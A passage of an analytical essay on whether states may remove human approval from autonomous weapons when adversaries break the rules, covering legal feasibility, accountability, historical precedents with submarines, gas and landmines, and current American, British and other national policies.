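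Reprisals may allow a narrow exception. American manuals give the example of a state that responds to an enemy's use of a weapon banned by the Hague Regulations of 1907 by using the same weapon against enemy combatants. If a future treaty bans autonomous weapons that target people but allows reprisals, and an enemy uses such weapons against the defender's soldiers, the defender might lawfully do the same. It could target only able-bodied soldiers in a place with no civilians, after a warning and until the enemy stops. But its weapons would have to recognise surrender and injury, which is among the hardest tasks for a drone without human supervision.

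### When checking is not feasible

A much stronger legal argument rests on feasibility, not reciprocity. Article 57 of the 1977 protocol requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything "feasible" to verify that the target is military. Britain, like many other states, understands "feasible" to mean practicable or practically possible in the circumstances at the time, including humanitarian and military considerations.

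The crew of the air base facing 40 incoming objects has time to review only 24. It can't feasibly review the other 16, and the law doesn't require it to let a missile hit the base because time ran out. If the system can identify incoming missiles well and the commander has checked what else is flying, automatic fire at the remaining 16 may be lawful. The same would be true if the enemy sending the raid obeyed the rules. When the raid ends, the crew can feasibly review targets again, so the justification for automatic fire ends.

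The circumstances include the defender's other options. Article 57 also requires feasible precautions in the choice of weapons and methods, so a crew that could approve the whole raid as a group, or send the most doubtful tracks to a person, can't skip those steps just because it can't review every track. It is less clear how far a government may rely on a staffing shortage it created. A battery with one operator may have no time to check anything, but if the army expected large raids and saved money on crews, its planners would have a weak claim to have done everything feasible.

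States can also stretch "feasible" to cover whatever is convenient. The ICRC's *Protecting civilians in good faith* (2025) asks states to read the Fourth Geneva Convention so as to preserve the balance between military necessity and humanity. Under the same approach to Article 57, lost time would be a reason to shorten a check when waiting endangers lives, but hardly when it only lowers the number of targets a force can strike in a day.

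The argument also has a legal limit. The duties to verify targets and minimise harm require only what is "feasible", but that qualifier doesn't apply to the ban on attacking civilians, the ban on weapons that nobody can direct at a specific military target, or the duty not to launch an attack likely to cause excessive civilian harm. An attacker must also cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is civilian. A force that sends a drone without a communications link gives up most of its ability to do this, so it needs better information before launch.

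These limits matter most when a drone searches for people in a populated area. Suppose jamming cuts a drone off from its operator over a village where enemy soldiers are hiding among residents. The operator can no longer verify targets, but that doesn't permit the drone to attack unverified ones. The force must treat a person as a civilian if in doubt, and the drone can turn back. Waiting outside a village usually means losing an opportunity, whereas a missile defence crew that waits may lose the base within seconds. If the force's own soldiers are under attack in the village and need help at once, they can often identify the target themselves.

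Klare (2019), in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Laws of War*, gives two examples of what such a drone would face. Fighters may cover an armed pickup truck with a tarpaulin so that it looks civilian, and snipers may fire from a building full of families. Better software may help with the truck, and Klare's doubts about that are now seven years old. The building is a different problem because the snipers are real targets, and someone has to judge whether killing them is worth the likely harm to the families. That depends on how the snipers are affecting the battle and whether there is another way to stop them.

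Lawyers and officers disagree about when a person has to judge whether a strike is proportionate. DiNapoli quotes Brian Burridge, a British air chief marshal, who took the law to mean that the last person involved before a strike should make the final judgement. DiNapoli also counts the control that people exercise earlier. Both views can be right for different missions, since a commander can judge the likely civilian harm in advance for a short search of an empty plain, but not for a six-hour search over a town.

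If trials in similar conditions proved that software was better than a tired soldier at distinguishing fighters from civilians, the duty to take feasible precautions could require a force to use it. That alone wouldn't justify removing the person, who may catch different errors. In the "Terminator mode" that Kokhanovskyy described, the drone kills everything it sees without distinguishing fighters from civilians, so using that mode in an inhabited village would be unlawful however heavy the jamming was.

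### Who answers for an error

Klare asks who is accountable when a machine decides to kill. The state is fairly clearly accountable, because under the 1977 protocol a party to a conflict is responsible for everything its armed forces do and may have to pay compensation for violations. Members of those forces chose the weapon, set its limits and launched it, so the state can't escape responsibility by blaming the software. In 2019, the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons endorsed a related principle, that accountability cannot pass to a machine.

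States sometimes pay compensation without accepting that they broke the law. In 1996, the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of Iranians killed on Iran Air Flight 655, without admitting liability. The US Navy had not punished the captain.

Punishing an individual is harder because a war crime depends on what the person knew or intended, as well as on the result. A commander who knowingly sends a drone to kill civilians is as guilty as one who orders soldiers to do it. An officer who honestly and reasonably relied on a well-tested system is probably not guilty. The difficult cases lie in between, such as a commander who knew that a drone misidentified one person in five and used it in a town anyway. Judges could call this reckless. The Yugoslavia tribunal accepted recklessness as enough for the crime of attacking civilians, but the International Criminal Court's statute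 generally requires intent and knowledge, so the same commander might be convicted in one court and acquitted in the other.

Some human responsibility remains when the operator is removed, but it moves to people farther from the death. Investigators can no longer ask one person why they pressed the button, and have to find out who widened the target list, lowered the confidence threshold and accepted the test results, and what each of them knew. An armed force can make this easier by requiring a named officer to approve those settings for each mission and by keeping a record. It should not give a supervisor two seconds to veto a shot and then blame that person for failing to do so.

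An enemy's crimes don't release a defender from its own legal obligations. If an enemy uses residents as shields and a defender kills them in a careless attack, both sides have broken the law.

### What a state owes its own forces

The rules on distinction and proportionality protect civilians, and an honest mistake that kills a friendly pilot does not normally violate them. A state's duty to prevent friendly fire comes mainly from its own law, its commitments to allies and what it owes the people it sends into danger. An enemy's violations do not weaken that duty, so Ukraine still has to protect its own pilots from friendly fire even though Russia has attacked Ukrainian hospitals.

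A British case shows how such a duty can work in court. In March 2003, one British Challenger 2 tank fired on another in Iraq, killing Corporal Stephen Allbutt and another soldier. Allbutt's widow and two wounded soldiers claimed that the Ministry of Defence had failed to provide proper identification equipment and training. The ministry relied on combat immunity, which protects decisions in battle from negligence claims. In 2013, the UK Supreme Court allowed the case to proceed because the doctrine did not clearly extend to decisions about equipment and training made long before the fighting. The court did not decide whether the ministry had been negligent. As with feasible precautions, the law makes much more allowance for the pressure of battle than for a failure to prepare.

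### Restraint owed to people who broke no rule

The moral case against reciprocity is that it harms people who aren't responsible for the violation. If an enemy general bombs a city, a defender who responds by taking less care to spare enemy civilians harms people who didn't order the bombing and often couldn't have prevented it. *Reappraising Reprisals against Enemy Civilians in Customary International Humanitarian Law* makes this objection to reprisals and adds that they tend to cause escalation rather than compliance.

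The objection is even stronger when a state is fighting an invasion on its own territory. If Ukraine lowered the safeguards on drones over an occupied Ukrainian town, it would mainly be endangering its own civilians in response to what Russia had done to them.

Soldiers who keep the rules still have a fair complaint. They may accept extra danger to protect the other side's civilians while the enemy doesn't do the same for theirs. That unfairness can justify sanctions, prosecutions and more help from allies, but the civilians didn't cause it. The complaint is stronger against rules that mainly protect soldiers from one another, such as a ban on a particularly cruel weapon. Soldiers on both sides benefit from such a rule, so it resembles a bargain, which may be why so many states found the old gas reservations acceptable.

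Deterrence could still justify a threat against civilians if it reliably saved more of them. But a government that doesn't care about its own population has little reason to fear the threat, and a government that does care may retaliate instead of stopping. Sofaer's argument works best against an enemy that is ruthless towards foreigners, protective of its own people and calm enough to back down. Some enemies may fit that description, but a defender would have to risk other people's lives to find out.

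### Supreme emergency

The American philosopher Michael Walzer defended the best-known exception in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977). He believed that civilians have a right not to be attacked and that ordinary military advantage never overrides it. But he thought a government may override that right in a "supreme emergency", when the danger is both imminent and of an extraordinary kind, such as enslavement or extermination, and only if the government has no other way to prevent the disaster.

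Walzer's example was Britain's bombing of German cities. After France fell in 1940, Britain faced Nazi Germany without another great power as an ally and had few means of attack except bombers. Walzer thought deliberately bombing cities might have been defensible then, but not once the Soviet Union and the United States had joined the war and a German victory had become unlikely. Most of the bombing took place in this later period. He was also inclined, with hesitation, to allow the exception when the threat was to one nation's survival rather than to civilisation at large.

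Those who regard any deliberate killing of innocent people as murder reject Walzer's exception altogether. Consequentialists, who judge acts by their results, ask why the number of lives at stake should begin to matter only when catastrophe is near. The Australian philosopher C. A. J. Coady objected in 2004 that Walzer favours states, since other groups facing destruction could make the same claim, and that leaders will declare emergencies too readily. Even in 1940, British leaders couldn't know that the bombing would help. A 1941 British study found that only about one in three of the crews who reported hitting their target had come within five miles of it.

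International humanitarian law has no general exception for defenders whose adversaries break the rules. The International Court of Justice came closest to recognizing one in 1996, when it said it could not decide whether using nuclear weapons would be unlawful if a state's survival were at stake.

A defender would need Walzer's supreme emergency argument only to justify something much worse than automatic fire at missiles during a raid, such as releasing drones over a city when it knew they couldn't tell residents from soldiers. The defender would have to be close to annihilation or enslavement, and the drones would need a real chance of preventing it. An enemy's war crimes may be evidence of what it would do after victory, but they don't make that victory imminent, and a state that is holding its lines is not in a supreme emergency. Even if these conditions were met, Walzer thought leaders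 who gave such an order would still be guilty of killing innocent people.

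## What happened when one side broke earlier restraints in war

An enemy's violations rarely release a defender from its legal duties, but governments don't always obey the law. In earlier wars, some copied an enemy's breach within months, while others held back for years. Some of the best-known cases involve submarines, poison gas and landmines.

### Submarines and merchant ships

The London Protocol of 1936 required submarines to follow the same rules as surface warships when they attacked merchant ships. A submarine could not sink a merchant ship without first putting the passengers and crew in a place of safety, unless the ship refused to stop or resisted a search. Lifeboats counted as a place of safety only if the weather was calm enough and land or another ship was close. Britain, the United States, Japan and Germany all accepted these rules.

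The rule that submarines must stop and search merchant ships before sinking them worked as a safeguard, because crews found out what they were about to sink. But it also made submarines surface, which took away most of their advantage of staying hidden. On the surface, a submarine is slow and fragile, and a merchant ship with a single gun may be able to sink it.

The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Trial of Admiral Doenitz* reports that Germany's prewar rules for attacking merchant ships included these limits. But on 3 September 1939, the day Britain declared war, a German submarine torpedoed the British liner Athenia without warning, killing more than 100 people. Germany denied sinking the ship and accused Churchill of doing it. The British concluded that Germany had already abandoned the rules. Erich Raeder, then head of the German navy, later claimed that an inexperienced commander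 had mistaken the liner for an armed cruiser, according to TracesOfWar's *Verdict Erich Raeder*. If Raeder was right, the British mistook an identification error for a change of policy, and an adversary could do the same when an autonomous weapon hits the wrong target.

Both sides then loosened their restraints step by step. Britain armed its merchant ships, had them report submarines by radio and announced on 1 October that it had told them to ram submarines if possible. In December, Karl Dönitz, who commanded the German submarines, ordered crews not to rescue people from the ships they attacked, as Nuremberg Media's *Court Presented With Order Banning U Boats to Save Sunken Ship* (2021) recounts. Germany declared zones where it would sink even neutral ships without warning. In May 1940, Britain announced that its forces would sink any ship they found at night in the Skagerrak, the strait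 between Denmark and Norway.

The United States skipped these stages and ordered unrestricted air and submarine warfare against Japan on 7 December 1941, hours after the attack on Pearl Harbor. Japanese submarines had hardly begun to attack American merchant ships by then. Admiral Chester Nimitz, who commanded the US Pacific Fleet for most of the war, later justified the order by citing Japan's surprise attacks that day. But Japan depended on ships for its oil and much of its food, so the United States would have had much the same military reason to sink them even if Japan had kept every rule. American submarines sank more than 1,100 merchant ships during the war.

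They also killed people on their own side. In October 1942, USS Grouper torpedoed the Lisbon Maru without knowing that it carried British prisoners of war. More than 800 prisoners died, partly because guards had shut them in the holds. A search would have revealed the prisoners, but the ship was also carrying Japanese troops, so the Protocol may not have protected it.

The Allies tried Dönitz at Nuremberg after the war. PHDN, a French website that combats Holocaust denial, reproduces the judgment. The judges declined to hold him guilty for attacking British armed merchant ships, which had been helping the navy find submarines and had orders to ram them. But they found that he had violated the Protocol by having neutral ships sunk in the declared zones and by ordering submarine crews not to rescue survivors. They held that a commander who could not rescue a ship's crew had to let the ship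 go.

But the judges did not base Dönitz's sentence on these violations. They cited in particular the British order for the Skagerrak and Nimitz's evidence that the United States had waged unrestricted submarine warfare from its first day in the war. Dönitz received ten years for other crimes. According to Citizendium's *Karl Doenitz*, his lawyer had hoped to use Nimitz's evidence to prove that the American navy read the rules exactly as Germany did, which would have made the German campaign legal.

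The ruling is therefore poor support for the claim that one side's breach cancels a rule. The judges took Allied conduct into account when they sentenced Dönitz, but they still found that he had broken the law. They also came close to distinguishing an adversary's lawbreaking from the military situation. They counted the actions of British merchant ships at sea in his favour when they judged his attacks on those ships, but did not accept those actions as an excuse for sinking neutral ships.

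The case is more discouraging as a guide to what states will do. Germany had declared similar zones in the First World War and Britain had copied them in retaliation, so the governments that wrote the Protocol knew how the rule might fail. It failed again because a navy that obeyed it could lose the submarine. Human approval may be just as hard to preserve where waiting for it would mean losing the ship or base. But a drone operator can often approve an attack from a safe distance, so forces have much less reason to drop that check.

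### Poison gas

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 in effect banned the first use of gas, but governments still expected gas attacks in the next war, and Britain gave its civilians masks. Germany, Britain, the Soviet Union and the United States all stockpiled gas, but none used it on a large scale on the battlefield in Europe. Germany did murder millions of people in gas chambers, so it held back only against enemies who could retaliate.

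Fear of retaliation partly explains why Germany did not attack the Allies with gas in the Second World War. In May 1942, Churchill warned that Britain would use gas against German cities if Germany used it against the Soviet Union. Germany had a nerve gas, tabun, that the Allies lacked, but a German expert told Hitler in 1943 that the Allies probably had it too. Overestimating the enemy helped to prevent an attack here, but in the two-player model it can lead a state to remove human control over its own weapons.

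Soldiers also doubted that gas was worth using. It depended on the wind, enemy troops had masks, and the gas could contaminate ground that an army wanted to cross. In *Cooperation under Fire* (1995), the American political scientist Jeffrey Legro attributed much of the restraint to such military preferences. In July 1944, after flying bombs had begun to hit London, Churchill asked his planners to consider gas attacks on Germany. They advised against it because gas would probably not be decisive and Germany would retaliate.

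Britain was prepared to use gas first. In June 1940, when a German invasion seemed close, the head of the army, John Dill, proposed using mustard gas on troops landing on British beaches, whether or not Germany had used it. Churchill favoured the idea and the forces made preparations, but the invasion never came. Germany had kept the rule against using gas, so Dill's argument rested entirely on Britain's military situation.

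Restraint was weaker outside Europe. Japan used gas repeatedly in China from 1937, against troops who often had no masks and could not retaliate with gas. In 1942, President Roosevelt threatened retaliation if Japan continued, but Japan did not stop at once and the United States never carried out the threat. Japan used almost no gas against American forces. Neither country had ratified the 1925 protocol, so America's ability to retaliate probably explains this difference better than the treaty does.

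Europe's wartime restraint on gas would be hard to repeat with automated weapons. Doctors can recognise gas injuries, so each side expected the other to notice a breach. Armies also have fewer doubts about automatic fire against missiles than they had about gas. The practice of keeping a weapon in reserve without using it carries over best, but even that has risks. In December 1943, German bombers attacked the Italian port of Bari and hit an American ship carrying mustard gas for possible retaliation. The gas killed dozens of people on the Allied side.

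### Landmines on Russia's border

An anti-personnel mine is a simple autonomous weapon. It explodes when someone steps on it or pulls a tripwire, without anyone approving the attack. Zachary Kallenborn, writing for Brookings, traces such weapons back to pressure-activated mines in the American Civil War.

The 1997 Mine Ban Treaty (Ottawa Convention) forbids its members to use, make, stockpile or transfer anti-personnel mines under any circumstances. Russia never joined, so laying these mines does not breach the treaty, but how it uses them can still violate international humanitarian law. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2025) reports that Russian forces modified commercial drones to scatter mines in and around the Ukrainian city of Kherson, killing dozens of civilians and injuring hundreds.

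In March 2025, the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland recommended leaving the treaty that bans anti-personnel mines. In *Statement by the Estonian, Latvian, Lithuanian, and Polish Ministers of Defence* (2025), published by the Polish Ministry of National Defence, they said that threats from Russia and Belarus had grown and that their forces needed "flexibility and freedom of choice". The Lithuanian Ministry of National Defence added that Russia is outside the treaty and uses mines heavily against Ukraine, which is a member, and that mines are a fairly cheap way to stop infantry.

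Finland followed in April. *Statement by President of the Republic of Finland Alexander Stubb* cited the country's defence needs and its long border with a state outside the treaty. According to The Barents Observer, the Finnish Defence Forces had concluded that mines would slow an attacker, reduce casualties among Finnish troops and be easy for conscripts to use.

Most of these reasons concern the military situation. A mine stops infantry equally well whether or not their own army lays mines, so Russia's mines do not obviously make Finnish ones more useful. In the two-player model, a side would gain about as much from copying as from acting first. *Från umbärlig till nödvändig?*, a study by the Swedish Defence Research Agency (FOI), supports this reading of Finland's decision. It gives the most weight to new assessments of Russian strategy and tactics after the fighting in Ukraine, but also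 mentions political shifts in Finland and the United States, and Finland's population and economy.

All five states could leave the treaty six months after giving notice. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania gave notice on 27 June 2025, and their withdrawals took effect on 27 December. Finland's took effect on 10 January 2026. Poland's took effect on 20 February, according to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026).

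Poland intends to acquire almost 15 million mines from domestic manufacturers, and its officials have raised the possibility of laying them along the border and exporting them, according to The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026). Finland plans to buy one million for about €100 million, according to Helsinki Times' *Finland plans to buy one million landmines for €100 million*. It had destroyed about as many by 2015 to comply with the treaty. Its army hopes to have contracts by the end of 2027 and domestic production by 2028. Lithuania plans to spend hundreds of millions of euros on mines and other munitions, according to UNN's *Finland officially withdrew from the Ottawa Convention*. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) names several countries that used anti-personnel mines over the past year, and none of the five is among them.

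Ukraine could not leave in the same way because a withdrawal does not take effect while the departing state is at war. In July 2025 it announced that it would suspend the treaty until the war ended. The other members rejected this, according to Süddeutsche Zeitung's *Landminen*, and Human Rights Watch says Ukraine is still bound. Ukraine has since made and used mines, including 3D-printed mines and mines dropped by drones. It is therefore breaking the treaty, while neighbours that fear an attack left lawfully in peacetime. This kind of exit clause encourages states that fear an attack to leave early, and a similar clause in a treaty on autonomous weapons could have the same effect.

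At least 22 treaty members objected to the five withdrawals, along with the ICRC, the UN secretary-general and more than 100 Nobel laureates. Their main worry is that mines go on killing civilians after a war ends. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines counted at least 6,929 people killed or injured by mines and other leftover explosives in 2025, at least 84% of them civilians. About half of the casualties were in Myanmar and Syria, which never joined the treaty, so the count is evidence of the weapons' danger but provides little evidence about the effect of the withdrawals.

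The departing governments say they will still follow international humanitarian law. Finland has promised to keep its mines in storage in peacetime, record where it lays any and remove them after a war. These promises address some of the objections, but an army may lose its records or the land before it can clear a minefield. Finland's decision also makes it harder to plan a joint defence with Sweden, which interprets its own treaty obligations strictly, according to FOI.

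The treaty still has 162 members, and Lebanon recently joined during a conflict. In Common Dreams' *As Hegseth Touts Autonomous Warfare Command, Human Rights Expert Pushes Civilian Protections*, Verity Coyle of Human Rights Watch argues that bans on mines and cluster munitions created norms that major powers outside the treaties eventually followed. That argument is now harder to make for mines. The United States sent some to Ukraine in 2024, Russia lays them on a huge scale, and the states that left the treaty did so because they no longer thought the ban was safe for them.

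Rebuilding a mine stockpile also gives neighbours more warning than changing software does. Finland needs a budget, contracts and a factory to rebuild its stock, and the work may take years. While still a member of a treaty, a state with armed drones could write software that removes the need for human approval, then install it on the day it leaves.

### Do states usually answer in kind?

Historical data can show what states tend to do, as distinct from what the legal rules on reciprocity allow. *When Do States Follow the Laws of War?* (2007), by the American political scientist James Morrow, uses data on how well states followed the rules on subjects such as prisoners, civilians, chemical weapons and conduct at sea in twentieth-century wars between states. *Gaming the Laws of War*, a review of his later book in the New Rambler Review, calls that work the most comprehensive empirical study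 of when the laws of war restrain states.

Morrow found that each side was more likely to comply when the other did, especially when both had ratified the relevant treaty. Democracies were more likely to comply if they had ratified, but ratification made no difference to how other governments behaved. A democracy facing an authoritarian enemy should therefore not rely on that enemy's ratification alone.

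Similar records on both sides do not prove that each was responding to the other, since both may have broken the rules because they were fighting the same desperate war. Morrow's later book, *Order within anarchy*, adds that violations tend to come early in a war. Quick retaliation could explain some of these early violations, but so could plans made before the fighting began, as with the American submarine campaign. If such plans are a major cause, a government's peacetime decisions may affect restraint more than any warning it gives after the first breach.

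Compliance also varied by subject, and was lower where individual soldiers could more easily break the rules on their own. A single soldier can mistreat a prisoner but usually cannot start a gas attack. This suggests that forces would find it easier to keep a human check on autonomous weapons if only headquarters could remove it than if every crew could switch it off.

But reciprocity depends on noticing what the other side does. Deminers can dig up a mine, and the survivors of a torpedoed ship can report the attack. Even at sea, some concealment was possible. In Harvard Law School's *Transcript for IMT*, a record of the Nuremberg trial, a speaker explained that the enemy was to be kept unsure which naval weapon had caused his losses. It is much easier to hide that a weapon attacked without a human check, so a state may respond to a breach that never happened.

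### What the public will accept

Public opinion can affect whether a government feels free to copy an adversary. Most Americans surveyed in *How do Americans feel about fully autonomous weapons* (Carpenter, 2013) opposed such weapons. Opposition was strongest among active-duty troops, whom automation might protect.

Horowitz (2016), in *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate*, used survey experiments to test whether circumstances change Americans' views of autonomous weapons. In such experiments, randomly chosen groups read different information before answering the same question, so differences in their answers should come from the information. People became more willing to develop autonomous weapons when they read that other countries or armed groups were doing so, and more willing to use them when this would protect American soldiers. *Public Attitude Toward Autonomous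 Weapons Systems*, in The Colgate Maroon-News, reports that Horowitz later said in a talk that moral qualms "go away" when adversaries already have the technology, though a rise in average support does not mean that everyone's qualms disappear.

The two effects roughly match the two reasons in Carns's argument. People may reasonably want their country to have a weapon in reserve without wanting it to fire unsupervised whenever an enemy's does.

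Carpenter's *How not to measure the public conscience* (Duck of Minerva, 2016) criticised the experiment. The title refers to a legal argument that weapons may be unacceptable if they offend the public conscience. What people would tolerate under threat may differ from what they think is right. Respondents were also told as fact what other countries were doing, whereas a minister usually has only an estimate.

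No one seems to have published a replication of Horowitz's comparison between people who heard that adversaries had the weapons and people who didn't. A later experiment, *Algorithmic Aversion?*, studied other influences on public attitudes, namely the risk of accidents, the difficulty of holding anyone responsible and the indignity of being killed by a machine. Horowitz's result is also about ten years old, and people who have since watched drones fight in Ukraine might answer differently.

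## How governments provide for taking the human out

A government that keeps automatic fire in reserve has to decide in advance when its forces may use it. Five questions help to compare the rules:

- Who may authorise removing the human? An officer under attack knows most about the raid, but also has the most to fear from waiting.
- What triggers it? Observers can confirm that 40 objects are approaching a base, whereas "need" is partly a matter of opinion.
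- Which targets and places does it cover? Automatic fire at missiles over the sea endangers far fewer people than automatic fire at vehicles in a town.
- How long does it last? If permission has no expiry date, it can outlive the raid that justified it.
- How do people record and reverse it? Without a record, investigators can't tell afterwards whether a person or a machine made the decision.

### The American directive

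The United States has published the most detailed answers, in Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires designers to build autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't define "appropriate" or require a human in the loop. The American government called the word flexible in a 2018 paper, because the right level differs between weapons and situations. People can also exercise this judgement well before the weapon fires. A captain who decides that a gun may fire at any fast object approaching the ship in the next hour has exercised judgement, although nobody approves each shot.

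A weapon must complete its attacks within the time and area that its commander intended. If it can't, it must break off or get further input from an operator. A jammed drone can't get that input, so on a plain reading of this rule it must break off. The armed forces must also test weapons in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts.

Most autonomous weapons also need a senior review. The under secretaries for policy and for research and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve the weapon before formal development. Before it enters service, the vice chairman and the under secretary for policy must approve it again, along with the under secretary for acquisition. They check, among other things, that the design takes account of risks to people and objects that aren't targets, that lawyers have reviewed the weapon, and that engineers can correct its software quickly.

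A weapon with both a human-approved mode and an autonomous mode also needs this review, as does a piloted drone that engineers later make autonomous. American policy therefore treats switching to autonomy as something to approve in peacetime. Without that approval, a regional commander may not modify a weapon to work outside the directive's exemptions, even when a battle is going badly.

The main exemption is for local defence. It covers weapons that an operator supervises and can stop, that target equipment, and that intercept "time-critical or saturation attacks" on an occupied base or a crewed ship or vehicle. Phalanx fits this description. Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the office that rewrote the directive, told Schneider in *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth* that when too many missiles approach a ship, an operator can "basically flip on the algorithm". A drone that searches a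 village for infantry doesn't fit the exemption. The exemption depends on the kind of attack, not on whether the enemy obeys the rules.

The directive's limits are looser than they look in two ways. A crewed aircraft may count as "equipment", a term the directive leaves to a separate Pentagon dictionary to define. The directive also exempts supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels, even when the attack is neither time-critical nor a saturation attack. That is odd, because a mistaken shot to protect a boat with no one aboard could kill someone.

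For weapons outside the exemptions, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review "in cases of urgent military need". Any of the reviewing officials may request the waiver. The directive doesn't define "urgent" or set an expiry date. The waiver removes only the review, so the weapon must still allow appropriate human judgement, go through testing and comply with the law of war. A waiver can get a weapon into service faster, but it doesn't permit anyone to switch off human approval during a raid.

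The public can't tell how well any of this works. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had yet needed the senior review. Breaking Defense (2023) wrote that this could mean either that no proposed weapon had met the conditions or that officials had waived the review for those that did. When DefenseScoop asked again, the Pentagon refused to discuss particular weapons (*After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews*, 2023). Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023) reports that an official gave campaigners the same answer, and calls for more transparency.

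Congress has since closed part of this gap by requiring the Pentagon to report each year on the autonomous weapons it approves and deploys, and to notify lawmakers of any waiver. At least the committees that receive those reports could then see whether waivers are rare.

### What changed in Washington in 2026

In April 2026, the Pentagon approved a new version of its joint targeting doctrine, the official guidance on how American forces choose what to attack. It didn't publish the document, but Bloomberg obtained a copy and described it in a report carried by NDTV. A new chapter on the future describes an expected move from systems in which a human starts each action to systems "where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". According to the chapter, the speed of future warfare and adversaries' advances in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

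Both reasons in that passage concern the military situation. The doctrine does not use Carns's argument that adversaries are unscrupulous, at least in the passages Bloomberg quoted. It warns that relying on AI alone raises serious moral and legal dilemmas and calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines", but it doesn't supply any. Commanders remain responsible for obeying the law of war whatever tools they use.

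When Bloomberg asked about the doctrine, a Pentagon official replied that the department "ensures that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that its AI doesn't autonomously select or strike targets. The official was describing the present and the chapter is about the future, so the reply doesn't directly contradict the doctrine. It is harder to reconcile with Phalanx and Patriot, which select and attack targets in their automatic modes. The official may not have counted their older software as AI, or may not have considered a single shot at a missile a "critical operational decision". Either way, the reply is too vague for a crew to know from it when they may switch to automatic.

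On 5 June, President Trump signed NSPM-11, a memorandum on AI in national security. It ordered the defense secretary to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and review it yearly after that, as CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* explains. CSIS wants the update to treat the software that links sensors, decisions and weapons as a weapon system in its own right. This would address a weakness, because a review of one drone can miss what happens when a network starts choosing targets for many.

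In its *Fact Sheet* (2026), the White House promises AI that is robust, steerable and controllable, with clear lines of accountability. Lawyers at Crowell & Moring, in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), thought the update might radically change the American approach. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) worried about a danger that the 2003 shootdowns had already shown, and asked Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth in a letter how the Pentagon would protect American and allied troops if the update shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgement.

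The 90 days ended on 3 September. No revised directive appears to have become public by early December, so the 2023 text is still the best guide to American policy. The law requires the Pentagon to tell the defence committees about a change to the directive within 30 days, so Congress might learn of one before the public.

Other decisions have moved faster. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that Hegseth announced plans for the command in September and that it should begin operating by 1 October 2027. According to the memo she obtained, the secretary can delegate powers he already has if Congress doesn't pass the necessary legislation. The plans will create a large organisation whose job is to get uncrewed weapons into use quickly, though none of this authorises a weapon to fire without approval.

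### Britain's unwritten exception

Britain's 2022 policy of "context-appropriate human involvement" is about as permissive as the American wording. People can be involved by supervising the weapon in real time or by setting limits before it operates. The policy therefore already allows some weapons, including the homing missiles that Carns mentioned in May 2026, to attack without a person approving each shot.

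His statement came three months after Britain began reviewing its rules for uncrewed and autonomous systems. If he meant missile defence or existing homing missiles, he was defending current practice and the policy needn't change. If he meant drones that search for soldiers on land, he was asking for a much bigger change. His explanation, that adversaries "won't care" about a human in the loop, would fit either meaning.

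Only the words "when required" in his statement resemble a condition for taking the human out. He didn't say who would decide that it was required, which targets would be allowed or when the human would return. Armed forces normally put such details in their rules of engagement, not in interviews, and Britain keeps its rules secret. It has a good reason to hide some of them, since an enemy who knew the exact speed that triggers automatic fire could fly slightly slower. But the government could publish which rank of officer may authorise automatic fire, and for how long, without helping an enemy much.

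Luke Pollard's assurance that Britain will comply with international humanitarian law doesn't establish when the human may be removed, because a government could arguably comply and still remove the human from many decisions. Britain's review could establish this by listing the permitted cases, as the American directive does for local defence.

### What Ukraine, Russia and China have said

Ukraine officially leaves the decision to strike to a human. According to The Cipher Brief's *Human vs. Machine*, however, defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov wants operators to be able to control drones from anywhere in the country, and ultimately wants the drones to be fully autonomous.

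Fedorov's reasons are the danger to drone operators and the shortage of soldiers, and have little to do with whether Russia respects the law. Russia's elite drone unit, Rubicon, hunts Ukrainian drone operators, and one brigade reported losing up to 70% of its operators in a week. Front-line units have only 50 to 60% of the soldiers they should have. Controlling drones remotely from a safe city would reduce the danger considerably and keep a person in the loop. It would help less with the shortage, unless each operator could handle several drones.

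Russia has told the UN expert group that humans should keep control of autonomous weapons but that each state should choose how. The methods it lists include limits on targets, time and area, and the ability to deactivate a weapon. On paper, this is close to British and American policy. Russia also did the most to weaken the treaty text in November 2026, so its statements may be designed to avoid binding commitments. They are poor evidence of how its forces fight, but Russia does not say in them that it has given up human control.

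China said in 2018 that it supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but it defined them very narrowly. A weapon would have to meet several conditions, including being impossible to stop once started, so a drone with a stop button would fall outside the ban. In 2024, China and the United States agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. That agreement does not cover conventional weapons, and China publishes little about the permissions it gives its units.

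| Rule or position | Who may authorise removal | Trigger | Targets and places | Duration | Record and reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American exemption for local defence | Ordinary weapons approval, then commanders under their rules of engagement | A time-critical or saturation attack | Equipment attacking occupied bases or crewed ships and vehicles | No limit in the directive | Officials should document the exemption; an operator can stop the weapon |
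| American waiver of the senior review (does not itself remove the human) | Deputy secretary of defense | "Urgent military need", undefined | Any autonomous weapon that needs the review | No limit in the directive | Notice to Congress; no set procedure for ending it |
| Britain | No public answer | "When required", in Carns's words | No public answer | No public answer | No public answer |
| Ukraine | No public answer | No public answer | Ban on autonomously targeting people in the final stage, under discussion | No public answer | No public answer |
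| Russia | The state, at its own discretion | No public answer | Limits on targets and area named as one possible method | Time limits named as one possible method | Deactivation named as one possible method |
| China | No public answer | No public answer | Opposes the use of a very narrow class of weapons | No public answer | No public answer |

The American exemption for local defence is the clearest about when it applies and which targets it covers. But even here the directive sets no time limit, so a gun could stay on automatic long after a raid unless other orders forbid it.

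### Have adversaries given up human control?

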